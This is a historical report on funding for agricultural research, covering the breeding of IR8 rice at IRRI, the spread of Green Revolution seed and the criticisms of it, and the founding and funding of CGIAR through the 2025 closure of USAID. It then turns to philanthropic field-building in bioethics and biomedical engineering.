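IRRI's breeders wanted a short rice for the same reason that Borlaug had wanted a short wheat. Peter Jennings, who ran the early breeding, tested whether lodging caused low yields by holding up tall rice plants with bamboo sticks and giving them nitrogen. The supported plants yielded about as well as short varieties, while unsupported plants given the same amount of nitrogen yielded less than plants given none.

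The short parent came from Taiwan, where breeders already had a high-yielding short variety in the 1950s. T. T. Chang, IRRI's geneticist, found that a single gene controlled the shortness. A plant is short only if it inherits the short version of this gene from both parents. When breeders cross a tall variety with a short one, the first generation is all tall, and a quarter of the second generation is short. Breeders could therefore see which plants to keep, and those plants would have only short offspring. Chandler writes that IRRI could never have moved so fast if the inheritance had been more complicated.

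In late 1962 Jennings made 38 crosses. The eighth was between Peta, a vigorous tall rice from Indonesia, and the short Taiwanese variety Dee-geo-woo-gen. It gave 130 seeds, and the plants that grew from them were all tall. Their seed produced about 10,000 plants, and the breeders discarded the tall and late-ripening ones. They sowed seed from the rest in a nursery infested with rice blast, a fungal disease, and removed the plants that caught it badly. They then picked the 298 best plants and sowed the seed of each in its own row. They chose plant 3 in row 288, and its descendants became IR8-288-3. IRRI announced the variety as IR8 in November 1966.

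The yields below are in tonnes per hectare.

| Where and when | Yield | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Farms in six Asian countries, 1954–58 | 1.4 | 1.4 in 1934–38 |
| IR8, research station in Thailand, 1965 wet season | 6.5 | Nearly twice the local variety |
| IR8, IRRI's farm, 1966 dry season | 8.2 | Best of 31 varieties |
| IR8, IRRI's farm, 1966 wet season | 5.4 | Second of 31 |
| IR8, Dokri station, Pakistan, 1966 | 10.2 | Local variety not given |
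| IR8, farmers in Laguna province, Philippines, about 1967 | More than 5 | Less than 3 with older varieties |

The national averages in the first row include unfertilised fields, bad soil and floods, while the stations had fertiliser and controlled water, so comparing the two would be unfair. The Thai trial and the Laguna farms are better comparisons because the old and new varieties grew in the same places. In both, IR8 yielded roughly twice as much as the old varieties. The Laguna farmers may have used more fertiliser on IR8, so the seed alone probably accounts for only part of the gain.

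IR8 had serious faults. Its grains were chalky and broke in the mill, and many Asians disliked how hard the rice became when it cooled. It was susceptible to bacterial blight and some strains of blast, although the Rockefeller Archive Center praises its "sturdy resistance to weather and disease". IRRI's seed committee had argued at length over whether to name it. A second variety, IR5, did better than IR8 with little fertiliser or poor water control, but tended to fall over when heavily fertilised in the rainy season.

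Plant breeding, including the breeding of short cereals, began before the foundations became involved, and government stations in Japan, Taiwan and the United States had done much of the groundwork for both wheat and rice. The foundations added a team that combined the best material from many countries, worked out why it succeeded and sent seed to anyone who asked. Without the foundations, someone would probably still have bred a variety like IR8, since Taiwan had already come close, but perhaps some years later and mainly for one country.

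### Who paid to spread the seed

In the Philippines, IRRI and the government both distributed IR8. IRRI's farm superintendent grew 71 tonnes from 88 kilograms of seed in one season by sowing thinly, spacing the seedlings widely and giving them plenty of nitrogen. IRRI gave two kilograms to any farmer who came to collect it, and 2,359 farmers did so in the second half of 1966. President Ferdinand Marcos visited IRRI in June 1966 and was impressed. A Manila newspaper called IR8 "miracle rice", a phrase IRRI's scientists avoided. A government agency then bought about 50 tonnes and had 43 farmers multiply it into some 2,600 tonnes in a season.

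India began with about 100 kilograms of seed from four Mexican wheats, which arrived at the government's Indian Agricultural Research Institute in October 1963. Indian scientists sowed them at several sites, where they did well compared with local varieties. M. S. Swaminathan, a geneticist who advised the agriculture minister, had already recognized their potential and invited Borlaug to India. CIMMYT reports that Pakistan later imported 42,000 tonnes of Mexican seed, Turkey 22,000 and India 18,000, which it calls the largest seed purchase in history up to then.

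Governments bought the seed, and their extension workers taught farmers how deep to sow it and when to water. The new wheats also needed far more fertiliser than India and Pakistan could make, and USAID loans paid for much of what they imported. All this cost far more than the research. The foundations paid for some of it. Ford, for example, hired a Californian rice specialist through IRRI to introduce IR8 in Pakistan. In Pakistan's sunny, irrigated fields IR8 could yield three or four times as much as local rice, though exporters preferred Basmati, which fetched a higher price. In 1967 USAID paid for three IRRI scientists to join an Indian government rice project at Hyderabad, which brought together breeders from states that had had little contact with each other.

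By 1968 USAID was paying to test and spread new varieties but still contributed nothing to the general running costs of the institute that bred them. This makes some sense for a government agency, because a minister could see a field of short wheat and ask for more, but paying for the next ten years of breeding meant trusting scientists whose results might come after an election. USAID also generally required borrowers to spend its loans on American goods, so fertiliser loans helped American manufacturers, while rice research threatened American rice farmers.

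### Criticisms of the Green Revolution

William Gaud, the head of USAID, named the change in a speech in March 1968. He called it the Green Revolution, in contrast to the "violent Red Revolution" of the Soviets (STEPS Centre, *Bellagio Conference on international agricultural research*).

Many critics say that the gains went first to farmers who were already better off. The new varieties did best with irrigation and fertiliser, and poor farmers on dry land had neither. Borlaug had selected his wheats partly on irrigated land in Sonora, and nearly all the celebrated yields came from well-watered stations, so the wheats' apparent adaptation to every climate was partly adaptation to good conditions. The seed business in the Philippines also went to the larger farmers, who formed an association to grow and sell the seed. Critics also blamed IR8 for harming the environment and for drawing corporate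 agribusiness into the Philippine economy.

The founders had thought of some of this. Rockefeller Foundation's *Lowell S. Hardin* reprints an account by an agricultural economist who worked with Hill at Ford. He recalls that foundation and aid officials meeting in Italy in 1969 worried that the new crops would widen the gap between small farmers and large landowners and deplete soil and water, but decided that the need for food outweighed these dangers. In 1967 CIMMYT had also started a project in the Puebla valley with some 47,000 mostly small-scale farming families who relied on rain.

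Defenders reply that the seed works as well on half a hectare as on 50, and that cheaper grain helped poor people in towns. Later surveys in Asia found that small farmers with irrigation adopted the new varieties about as widely as large farmers, though often later. This answers much of the complaint about farm size but little of the complaint about water, because farmers who could not irrigate got no extra grain and had to sell their crops at prices that other farmers' harvests had pushed down.

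Another criticism is that the programme served American foreign policy. The evidence for this is strong, and much of it comes from insiders. Chandler writes that Ford went into Indian villages partly for fear that hungry countries would fall "into the Communist camp". In Mexico the aim was a wartime alliance, and Serrano-Bosquet and Enríquez-Rodríguez (2024) study how American politicians' and Rockefeller officers' ideas about Mexican farming shaped the programme. But the governments that took the seed had their own aims. India disliked depending on American grain, and López Mateos wanted Mexico to lead other developing countries. The Cold War probably influenced the research mainly by making speed and total output a higher priority than who grew the food, though hungry people also had reason to care about speed and output.

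Several historians doubt the largest claim made for the programme, that it prevented mass famine. CIMMYT says that the wheat "ultimately saved hundreds of millions of people from starvation". Hardin points out that William and Paul Paddock forecast in the 1960s that India would suffer famine by 1975, but that India had achieved "food independence" by then. However, the Paddocks' forecast may simply have been wrong, and an official in the 1960s who wanted money for aid had reason to repeat it.

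The new varieties also came too late to do much about the food crisis that the failed monsoons of 1965 and 1966 caused in India. The rice variety IR8 was not named until late 1966. India had 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed, enough to plant some 180,000 hectares at the usual rate of about 100 kilograms per hectare. At three tonnes per hectare, that land would have produced 540,000 tonnes, when India was harvesting more than ten million tonnes of wheat a year. Grain shipments from America and the return of the rains ended the emergency. But the new wheat could do a great deal for the grain supply of the 1970s, because a crop saved entirely for seed would have planted 30 times as much land the following season. How many lives that saved depends on what India would have done otherwise, and it could have imported more grain, ploughed more land or rationed what it had.

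## CGIAR and the shift to shared public funding, 1969 to 2026

By 1969 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations were paying for four crop research centres. IRRI in the Philippines and CIMMYT in Mexico had already produced their famous rice and wheat. The International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) in Nigeria and the International Center for Tropical Agriculture (CIAT) in Colombia had barely started, so most of their costs still lay ahead. Public money had come to molecular biology without the foundations asking for it, but they sought it for crop research. Within two years they had persuaded governments and international agencies to share the costs through a new body, the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR).

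Accounts differ on how much the four centres cost. *The CGIAR at 40*, the official history by former CGIAR staff member Selçuk Özgediz, reports that each foundation spent $3 million a year on them. The centres' combined core budgets were $10 million in 1971, and the foundations expected them to reach $16 million by 1975. (Recipients may spend core money as they judge best, but restricted money only on what the donor names.) *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, by the economists Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), puts the centres' total for 1970 at $14.8 million. That figure probably includes buildings, which Ford had agreed to pay for in Nigeria.

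An often repeated figure for 1969 is much lower, at $2.3 million. It appears in a memoir that the Ford economist Lowell Hardin wrote more than 30 years later and the Rockefeller Foundation reprints. It can hardly be the whole cost, because the two foundations had put about $17 million into IRRI alone by the end of 1968, or nearly $2 million a year, and in 1969 they were also running CIMMYT and setting up two new centres. Hardin may have remembered only one category of grant. His figure exaggerates how much funding grew when public donors joined. Donors committed $20.2 million in CGIAR's first year, which is about nine times Hardin's figure but only about a third more than the centres' total for 1970.

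### The Bellagio meetings

In April 1969 George Harrar, by then president of the Rockefeller Foundation, invited the heads of the main aid agencies to the foundation's villa at Bellagio, on Lake Como. According to *Solving "Second-Generation Development Problems"*, a chapter on the meetings by the historian Mueller, the guests included the heads of the Ford Foundation, the World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The directors of the American, British, Canadian, French, Japanese and Swedish aid agencies also attended. Eight expert advisers, including Hardin, brought the total to 24.

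Harrar wanted the agencies to see research as a better answer to hunger than shipments of food. Hardin recalled that two exchanges decided the meeting. Someone asked whether traditional farmers would adopt new methods. Forrest Hill of Ford answered that they would if the methods paid, and that in India people had to guard plots of the new wheat day and night against seed thieves. Later the advisers reported that rice research had earned financial returns of more than 50%. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, then told them, "I will help you raise the money you need," provided the centres could do that. John Hannah, the head of USAID, suggested that the American government might give a dollar for every three from other donors.

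Hannah's offer was probably worth more than McNamara's at that point. It gave other governments a reason to join, since every $3 they contributed would bring in another $1 from the United States, and it gave Congress a 25% limit on the US share. Dana Dalrymple, who later handled CGIAR matters at USAID, remembered McNamara saying in 2004 that Hannah had been the real risk-taker.

The participants also discussed what Hardin called later-generation problems in trade, marketing and the distribution of income, which would begin once the worst food shortages were over. He asked whether aid should be limited to science and technology, and proposed a social-science institute that governments could consult. William Myers, a vice-president of the Rockefeller Foundation, was more worried that population growth would use up the new harvests by the end of the century.

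McNamara followed up in October with identical letters to the heads of FAO and UNDP. He proposed that the three agencies raise long-term money for the four centres and, as opportunities arose, for new ones. They would set up a consortium or research fund but take no part in designing or managing the research. He expected most of the money to come from governments and foundations.

The second meeting, in February 1970, brought technical staff from the agencies back to Bellagio to rank research needs. They concluded that farmers in harsher places needed new technology too. Mueller argues that the wider questions about trade and social reform had already dropped out of the discussions by then. The meeting was about research, which was what the foundations and their experts knew how to supply.

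The heads of the agencies met again at Bellagio on 8 and 9 April 1970. According to the catalogue summary of notes by Sterling Wortman of the Rockefeller Foundation (Wortman 1970, *Conference of Heads of Assistance Agencies, Bellagio, Italy, April 8-9, 1970*), USAID agreed to cover the four centres' $225,000 deficit for 1970, and the World Bank was to go ahead with a consortium if its governors approved. McNamara estimated that the centres would cost about $44 million a year by 1975, including $10 million a year to build new centres one after another.

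The $225,000 was only about 1.5% of what the centres received that year. But until then USAID had paid only for particular projects. By helping to cover a general deficit, it was now helping to keep the centres themselves open.

Several of the officials also insisted that the foundations continue to lead in planning the centres and making sure they stayed well managed. The public agencies were offering money but did not want to run laboratories in Mexico or Nigeria.

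The last of the four preparatory meetings, known as Bellagio IV, took place in New York in December 1970. Participants considered five studies of possible new programmes and thought only one was ready, for an institute on the crops of dry, unirrigated land in Asia. Lewis Roberts of the Rockefeller Foundation, who wrote the study on beans and other food legumes, advised the agencies to take on that work only if they would fund it for at least 15 years.

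### The design agreed in 1971

McNamara's board at the World Bank needed persuading to spend some of the bank's own income on research. The agencies also argued about whether the bank or FAO should lead, and whether the donors should pool their money. They chose the name "consultative group" because "consortium" suggested a firmer commitment. The group first met in Washington on 19 May 1971, and 17 of the 28 delegations said they were ready to join.

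Each CGIAR donor decided which research centres to support and by how much, rather than pooling its money with the others. CGIAR had no legal existence or constitution, and it could not tax its members. The World Bank supplied a chairman and a small secretariat, and the donors met and made decisions by consensus. Five governments represented the developing countries for two years at a time. Each research centre was an independent legal body with its own international board.

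A Technical Advisory Committee of scientists and economists, half of them from developing countries, held this loose arrangement together. Its first chairman was John Crawford, an Australian economist who had advised McNamara. Its members included Harrar and M. S. Swaminathan, who had helped bring Borlaug's wheat to India. The committee studied gaps in research, recommended new centres and judged the work of existing ones. Most of the donors' representatives were not scientists, so they relied heavily on the committee.

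In a normal year, each centre sent its programme and budget to the committee for review, and donors then pledged as much as they liked. The World Bank, as "balancing donor", gave its money last, to centres whose approved budgets the other donors had not fully funded. Centres therefore had a financial reason to follow the committee's advice, even though the committee had no money of its own.

The foundations gave up ownership of the centres but kept a good deal of influence. Ford, for example, acted for the group in setting up the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics, which opened in India in 1972. The new donors also kept the foundations' method almost intact, paying for international institutes with their own staff and boards because IRRI had worked that way. Public money changed how scientific projects were selected far less here than in biology, where the NIH's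 review panels replaced Weaver.

### Who paid

Except in the last row, the table gives the centres' total income or spending, not adjusted for inflation. The foundations' shares for 1980, 1990 and 2010 are estimates from ten-year lists of the largest donors in CGIAR's history.

| Year | Total | Foundations' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $14.8 million | The largest part, exact share uncertain |
| 1972 | $21 million | 49% (Ford, Rockefeller and Kresge) |
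| 1980 | $141 million | Probably under 10% |
| 1990 | $305 million | Ford and Rockefeller at most about 4% each |
| 2010 | $673 million | About 5% (Gates) |
| 2017 | $812 million in 2016 prices | 12% (Gates) |

On these figures the handoff was only just complete by 1972. The American government paid another 19% that year, and a handful of other rich countries and international agencies paid the rest. Over the 1970s, Ford and Rockefeller together gave $44 million, while the American government gave $135 million. The two foundations kept giving, but everyone else's grants grew much faster, and by the 1980s neither foundation was among the ten largest donors.

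The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation reversed this pattern. It began giving in 2004 and was the largest single donor by 2011. *Evolution of CGIAR Funding*, a brief review by Beintema and Echeverría for CGIAR's fiftieth anniversary, puts the foundation's share of CGIAR funding at 1% in the 2000s and 10% in the 2010s. The first figure looks too low. According to CGIAR's own list, the foundation gave $219 million from 2001 to 2010, more than a third of what the United States gave in the same years. The review puts the American share at 13%, which would put the foundation's share above 4%.

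So one of the field's two largest donors is once again an American foundation, although governments still pay most of the cost.

### More centres and more aims

For ten years the new arrangement brought in money faster than its founders had expected. The number of donors rose from 17 to 29, and the group added nine centres to the original four, including centres for potatoes in Peru, livestock in Kenya and Ethiopia, dryland farming in Syria, and crop seed collection and storage in Rome. Spending grew by 14.3% a year after inflation from 1971 to 1982, according to Weltagrarbericht's *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST and Consequences for Development*, a chapter from an international assessment of farm research. At that rate, spending more than quadrupled, to a level that two foundations could not have paid for.

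Growth then slowed, but the list of aims kept getting longer. Around 1990 the donors wanted CGIAR to work on forests, water and fisheries as well as food crops. They voted to add forestry before the advisory committee had finished studying the question. The committee then recommended a single forestry institute, but the donors chose to have two, one for forests and one for trees on farms. They had promised, or at least implied, that extra money would come with the extra centres, but it never arrived. The 13 older centres' income fell in real terms for several years while the five new centres grew. For 1992 the centres needed $332 million and donors pledged $251 million.

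Ismail Serageldin, the World Bank official who became CGIAR's chairman in 1994, prevented a collapse partly by raising money and partly by changing what counted as funding for the approved research agenda. The World Bank put up a special $20 million to match new gifts from others. CGIAR also added to the agenda some projects that the centres had been running outside it, along with their grants. The official history correctly records that donors funded the 1994 agenda in full, but some of the improvement came from reclassifying money the centres already had.

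Alston and colleagues show that the share of CGIAR's spending that went to raising farm output fell from 70% in the mid-1970s to 34% in the early 2000s. Over the same period, the share for policy research rose from 1% to 16%, and the share for work on the environment and conserving biodiversity rose from 11% to 28%. A World Bank evaluation concluded that CGIAR had become "less focused".

This was not obviously a mistake, because some of the new work addressed criticisms of the first wheats and rices. Hardin's social-science institute was also founded, as the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington, and joined CGIAR in 1980. But part of the money for the new work came out of breeding, because the total budget hardly grew in real terms between 1980 and 2000.

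### Core money and restricted money

Alston and colleagues estimate that core money made up about three-quarters of the centres' funding in the 1970s and early 1980s. Its share fell to about half by 2000 and a third by 2010. All the net growth since 2000 has come from money that donors reserved for particular projects or programmes.

Donors restricted their money so that they could show what it had bought. An aid minister can tell a parliament that a grant paid for drought-tolerant maize in Zambia, but cannot say what $5 million towards a centre's general budget bought. As more donors restricted their money, the centres spent more effort competing for the same few sources. The advisory committee also lost its influence, because it had depended on money that could follow its advice. In the 1990s the World Bank stopped being the balancing donor and began to match what others gave, so its money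 went to whatever was already popular with them.

When donors fund individual projects, work that none of them wants credit for goes short of money. A breeding centre's seed bank, for example, is a cold store holding many thousands of varieties, and staff have to grow samples from time to time to keep the seed alive. A three-year project to breed disease-resistant beans may depend completely on seed from that store, but the project's donor pays for the breeding, and every other donor can hope that somebody else is paying for the store. When CGIAR reorganised its funding in 2011, it had to approve a separate proposal to maintain the seed banks.

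Restricted grants are also short. Beintema and Echeverría found that projects of less than three years had become common. Roberts had warned in 1970 that legume breeding needed at least 15 years of firm support. A breeder would now have to win at least five such grants in a row to cover that period.

Still, restricted funding may not be to blame for a shortage of core money. Total funding grew strongly between 2007 and 2014, after food prices jumped, and governments might not have given the extra money without a say in its use.

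### From loose group to One CGIAR

People inside and outside CGIAR tried repeatedly to centralise it. In 1998 a panel under Maurice Strong, a Canadian diplomat and businessman, recommended a legal corporation with a central board and a chief executive. The donors and research centres refused. In the next attempt, donors were to fund large joint programmes open to outside researchers. These programmes were meant to take in half of all CGIAR research within five years but never came close. They brought in some new money but also diverted some that would have gone to the centres.

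A more thorough reform began in 2008. The donors replaced the old group with a central fund at the World Bank and a consortium of the centres, much as McNamara had proposed in his letters of 1969. The fund was meant to pay for research through 15 programmes on subjects such as rice, wheat and climate change. Donors could give through two "windows". The fund's council would allocate money given through the first, while money given through the second went to a programme the donor chose. Donors then insisted on a third window that passed money straight to a named centre.

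Donors quickly moved towards the third window. CGIAR (2016) reports that the first two windows' share of the fund fell from 84% in 2011 to 44% in 2015, and that the first window's share fell from 66% to 22%. The reform could not make donors use the central fund it had created, and much other money bypassed it. From 2011 to 2019, direct agreements between a donor and a centre received an average of 47% of all CGIAR funding, and the first two windows received 27%.

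The World Bank also considered phasing out its contribution in 2015, which surprised American supporters of the centres. Peter McPherson, a former head of USAID, was behind a letter campaign urging it to continue. The bank kept paying, according to The Hagstrom Report's *World Bank continues CGIAR funding only after U.S. push to maintain it*.

CGIAR's funding peaked at more than $1 billion in 2014. By 2019 it was 29% lower in real terms, and CGIAR was planning another reorganisation, called One CGIAR. The reorganisation gave the centres a common board and a single executive team, and some centres merged or began to share a director. It came closer than any earlier reform to the corporation that the donors had rejected 20 years before. Declining income probably made the centres more willing to accept the change.

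### What the research returned

The best-known estimate of CGIAR's value is that each dollar spent has returned about ten dollars in benefits. Alston and colleagues reached this estimate in three ways. They first collected the published studies of returns to crop research in developing countries and converted the results to benefit-cost ratios. The median ratio was about 10 to 1 for both CGIAR and national research programmes.

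In their second method, the economists compared the benefits of a few great successes with the cost of all CGIAR's research. Nine studies of improved crop varieties, which they extended to 2020, gave total benefits of $1,783 billion. CGIAR's research up to 2010 cost $59.7 billion. Both figures are present values, which means that the economists added interest to money from earlier years, so the cost is much higher than the $11 billion that donors gave in CGIAR's first 40 years. They credited CGIAR with a quarter of the benefits and its national partners and others with the rest, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 7.5 to 1. In their third method, they looked at the growth in farm productivity across all developing countries from 1960 to 2016. If research caused half of that growth, CGIAR and the national programmes together produced benefits of about 10 times their cost.

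The three methods are less independent than they look, because two of them rely on the economists' assumption about how much of the benefit to credit to CGIAR. On the second method, CGIAR's research would have paid for itself if it deserved only 3.4% of the benefits, and would have returned 3 to 1 at 10%. The research could therefore still have been worth its cost if CGIAR deserved much less credit than the economists assumed, but the return would have been lower than 10 to 1.

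The evidence has other weaknesses. Economists tend to evaluate varieties that farmers adopted, which would raise the median in the first method. The benefits also depend on what farmers would have grown otherwise. If the centres brought varieties such as IR8 forward by five or ten years, they should get credit only for those years. The economists acknowledge that they did not measure effects on poverty.

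The Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, which campaigns for more public spending on farm research, paid for the study. It also published a short version with a less cautious title, Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), *The Magic of CGIAR Research*. The economists then published an academic journal version, Alston, Pardey and Rao (2022), *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research*.

The returns also come overwhelmingly from breeding staple crops. They are good evidence about the work that the foundations started and public donors expanded in the 1970s, but they provide little evidence about the forestry, policy and environmental research that later took a large part of the budget. Alston and colleagues conclude that governments should at least double public spending on farm research, but an average return over 50 years doesn't show what the next dollar would earn, especially if it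 went to a different kind of work.

### The closure of USAID

The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and cancelled most of USAID's programmes within weeks. On 1 July it closed USAID as a separate agency and moved what was left to the State Department. The United States had been CGIAR's largest donor in most years since 1971. In 2017 it gave $150 million (in 2016 prices), or 18% of CGIAR's funding, and its average share for the 2010s was 17%.

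If the whole American contribution disappeared, the centres would lose nearly a fifth of their income, on top of the fall since 2014. They employed more than 9,000 people in 2023, so a proportional cut would eliminate 1,500 to 1,700 jobs. About 85% of the staff in 2010 were outside the internationally recruited grades, so most of the losses would presumably fall on technicians and field workers in the host countries. This estimate is rough, because the actual losses depend on which grants the State Department kept, and they will have varied a great deal between centres.

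Restricted funding would make the losses more uneven. A centre can spread a cut in core money over all its work and protect what matters most. But if a donor cancels a project, its staff lose their funding at once, perhaps in the middle of a breeding cycle, and the centre often has little core money to pay them until it finds another donor.

Replacing the money would be hard. The Gates Foundation, the second-largest donor in 2017, gave $98 million that year and would have had to give two and a half times as much to fill the gap on its own. It has said it will spend its endowment and close by the end of 2045. Britain, which paid 8% of CGIAR's costs in the 2010s, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

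Middle-income countries are better able to pay. As a group they now spend more on public farm research than rich countries, and China overtook the United States in 2010. Yet poor and middle-income countries together supplied only 8.5% of CGIAR's funding in 2017, and they would have to roughly triple their contribution to replace American funding. Their governments have put most of their research money into their own institutes, which their farmers use.

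The 1971 design limited the harm because the centres did not depend on one funder, as AI laboratories had depended on ARPA. In 1972 the American government and the American foundations together paid 68% of CGIAR's costs, and the foundations could not afford to give more, so a similar decision in Washington then might have closed some of the centres. By 2017 the American government and the Gates Foundation together paid 30%. But most of the other donors are also rich-country governments, which tend to cut aid at about the same time, so having many donors protects the centres less than it would if those cuts were unrelated.

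## Four later cases, from bioethics to nanotechnology

The founders of CGIAR sought government money in 1969 and got it within two years. Private donors who backed newer fields after the mid-1960s had more mixed results. Governments took up bioethics, biomedical engineering and rice biotechnology in different ways and to different extents. The American government spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but almost none of it went to the people who had popularized the word.

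Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, covers bioethics and nanotechnology. He worked for the Open Philanthropy Project (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know how donors had built up young fields. He drew on existing collections of philanthropic successes, his colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He mostly chose cases that had good written histories and resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016.

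He read or skimmed more than 50 books for the project. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but looked at the other seven cases much more quickly, and he warns that his impressions of those are more likely to be wrong. His choice of cases makes the study useful for finding parallels but poor for judging how often field-building works, though he included two fields that barely grew, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics.

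His main finding is that donors have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. The Hartford Foundation used nearly all of them for geriatrics, the medicine of old age. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about elderly patients into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject.

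Muehlhauser also found that funding sources vary widely between fields. Small donors paid for most of the environmental and animal welfare movements. A few conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989 to build up law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended a seminar in the subject. Governments did not take over the funding of any of these fields from philanthropy. The Veterans Administration may have done more for American geriatrics than Hartford, but it had begun its work on ageing in the 1970s, before Hartford turned to the subject.

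### Bioethics

Until the 1960s American doctors mostly settled ethical questions in medicine themselves. From 1903 the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles by his own conscience. Then new techniques such as heart transplants raised questions that a doctor's conscience did not obviously settle. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The medical profession mostly regarded these questions as a distraction, and theologians, philosophers and others began to work on them full time.

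Foundations gave these people somewhere to work. In 1969 Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded the Hastings Center in New York State. Its early money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, two individual donors (one of them John D. Rockefeller III) and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. By its own account, the centre's first major project was on brain death. Transplant surgeons needed to know whether patients whose brains had stopped working but whose hearts were still beating counted as dead, because they wanted to take organs from them. Callahan had expected a staff of four or five at most, but the centre soon outgrew that. It also started the field's leading journal.

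The Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million to set up a second institute, which opened at Georgetown University in July 1971. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. According to the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers*, the Hastings Center avoided ties to any university for fear of losing its mix of disciplines, while the Kennedy Institute created professorships and a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophers. The Kennedy Foundation also paid for early teaching programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin.

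Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders together spent between $10 million and $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. That is only three to six years of Warren Weaver's average spending on biology, and Weaver's dollars were worth more.

The money proved useful when the government needed advice. In 1974, after the Tuskegee scandal, Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher whom the Kennedy Institute had recently hired, became the main author of its 1978 Belmont Report. The report set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. American rules on human research are still based on them. Beauchamp and James Childress also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became the standard textbook. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required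 a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one, and their teachers used Beauchamp and Childress's book because doctors had written nothing comparable.

A later presidential commission had an even quicker effect. It encouraged hospitals to set up ethics committees and published a model law for doing so. A 1983 survey had found them in only 4.3% of larger hospitals, but by 1985 the figure was 60%. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of hospital, though that could hardly explain the whole difference.

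The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, compares this with Europe. European doctors faced the same new techniques, but their professional societies had never given up medical ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated with the legal authorities over euthanasia without involving bioethicists in any major decision. So Baker thinks American bioethicists gained their influence because American medical societies had given up that role. That makes the foundations' contribution look smaller but still important. They had paid for the people who could advise the government, but they hadn't created its need for advice.

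Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the early donors, though he says this is hard to know. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey thought it "highly likely" that the field would have been stillborn without private foundations and federal agencies, so they credit government with some of the early support.

Bioethics is a weak example of funding passing from philanthropy to government, because a federal agency was among the first funders and universities housed almost all the dozens of centres that followed. From 1990 the NIH set aside a few per cent of its spending on the human genome for research on ethical, legal and social questions, which gave the field steadier public money. Government had given bioethicists authority about ten years earlier, when it turned the Belmont principles into regulations. Many doctors resented this because they thought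 medical expertise was necessary, and perhaps sufficient, to answer questions of medical ethics. They also thought the early bioethicists were too cautious about new treatments.

### Biomedical engineering and the Whitaker Foundation

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who built a small maker of electrical connectors into the international company AMP, died in 1975. He and his wife left $131 million to a foundation whose purpose was no more specific than improving people's lives. His family chose to focus on biomedical engineering because he had paid for a professorship in technology and health at MIT and for heart research elsewhere. He disliked bureaucracy, and the foundation's founding papers suggested that it spend everything within 40 years of his death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation’s Demise* (2006).

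In 1991 the Whitaker Foundation's governing committee decided that the foundation would close in 2006 (Bloom 2005, *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*). The NIH and NSF were turning down proposals that combined engineering and medicine, and the committee thought that only a large sum spent quickly would change that. Yearly spending rose from $14 million to $60–70 million (The Scientist, *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*). By the end the foundation had given $825 million, including $275 million to early-career researchers in its last 15 years, and had helped to create 30 university departments. Universities had to match its grants, or come close, so that they would have a stake in the departments after it closed.

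The grants supported some scientists until they could compete for public money. Darrell Irvine, who was using artificial scaffolds to study immune cells, received one of the last grants, in 2003. He told Bloom that the NIH would have been extremely unlikely to fund him then, because he had a short track record and little data. Two years later, he thought his results would persuade the agency to fund him.

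The Whitaker Foundation planned its closure 15 years in advance and set a date for it. In the late 1990s it told universities and other donors about the closure, and two private funders, the Coulter Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, began making grants in the field. In December 2000 Congress created the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering within the NIH. Radiologists, rather than Whitaker, did most of the work of getting the institute created.

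Most of the NIH's institutes deal with one disease or organ. Scanners and engineered materials are useful in many diseases, so research on them didn't fit any one institute, and scientists sometimes tailored a general proposal to a particular disease to get it funded. Radiologists had been complaining about this since the mid-1970s, and in 1995 they founded the Academy of Radiology Research. According to Physics Today's *New NIH Institute Seeks to Serve Physicists and Engineers in Medicine*, its sole purpose was to lobby for a new institute. The NIH's director, Harold Varmus, opposed the idea, so the radiologists went to Congress. Douglas Maynard, a North Carolina radiologist, persuaded Representative Richard Burr of his state to introduce a bill in 1996 for an institute devoted to imaging alone.

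That bill failed, and so did a second in 1997. Meanwhile the engineers were pursuing their own campaign through the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE). Whitaker did contribute to this campaign by helping to pay for AIMBE's creation in 1991, according to Hendee, Chien and colleagues (2002) in *The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering*. AIMBE supported the engineers who got Congress to demand a report on bioengineering at the NIH. In 1995 the outside experts on the review for that report recommended a central bioengineering office with its own research money.

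The two groups joined forces in 1998, and Burr's third bill included engineering. The radiologists still ran the campaign. Their director, Edward Nagy, didn't mention Whitaker when he described the campaign in the NIH History Office's *Edward Nagy Interview* (2005), and he said that his side had supplied all three witnesses for the House hearing. The House passed the bill unanimously in September 2000, the Senate passed it on its last evening in session, and it became the last law President Clinton signed.

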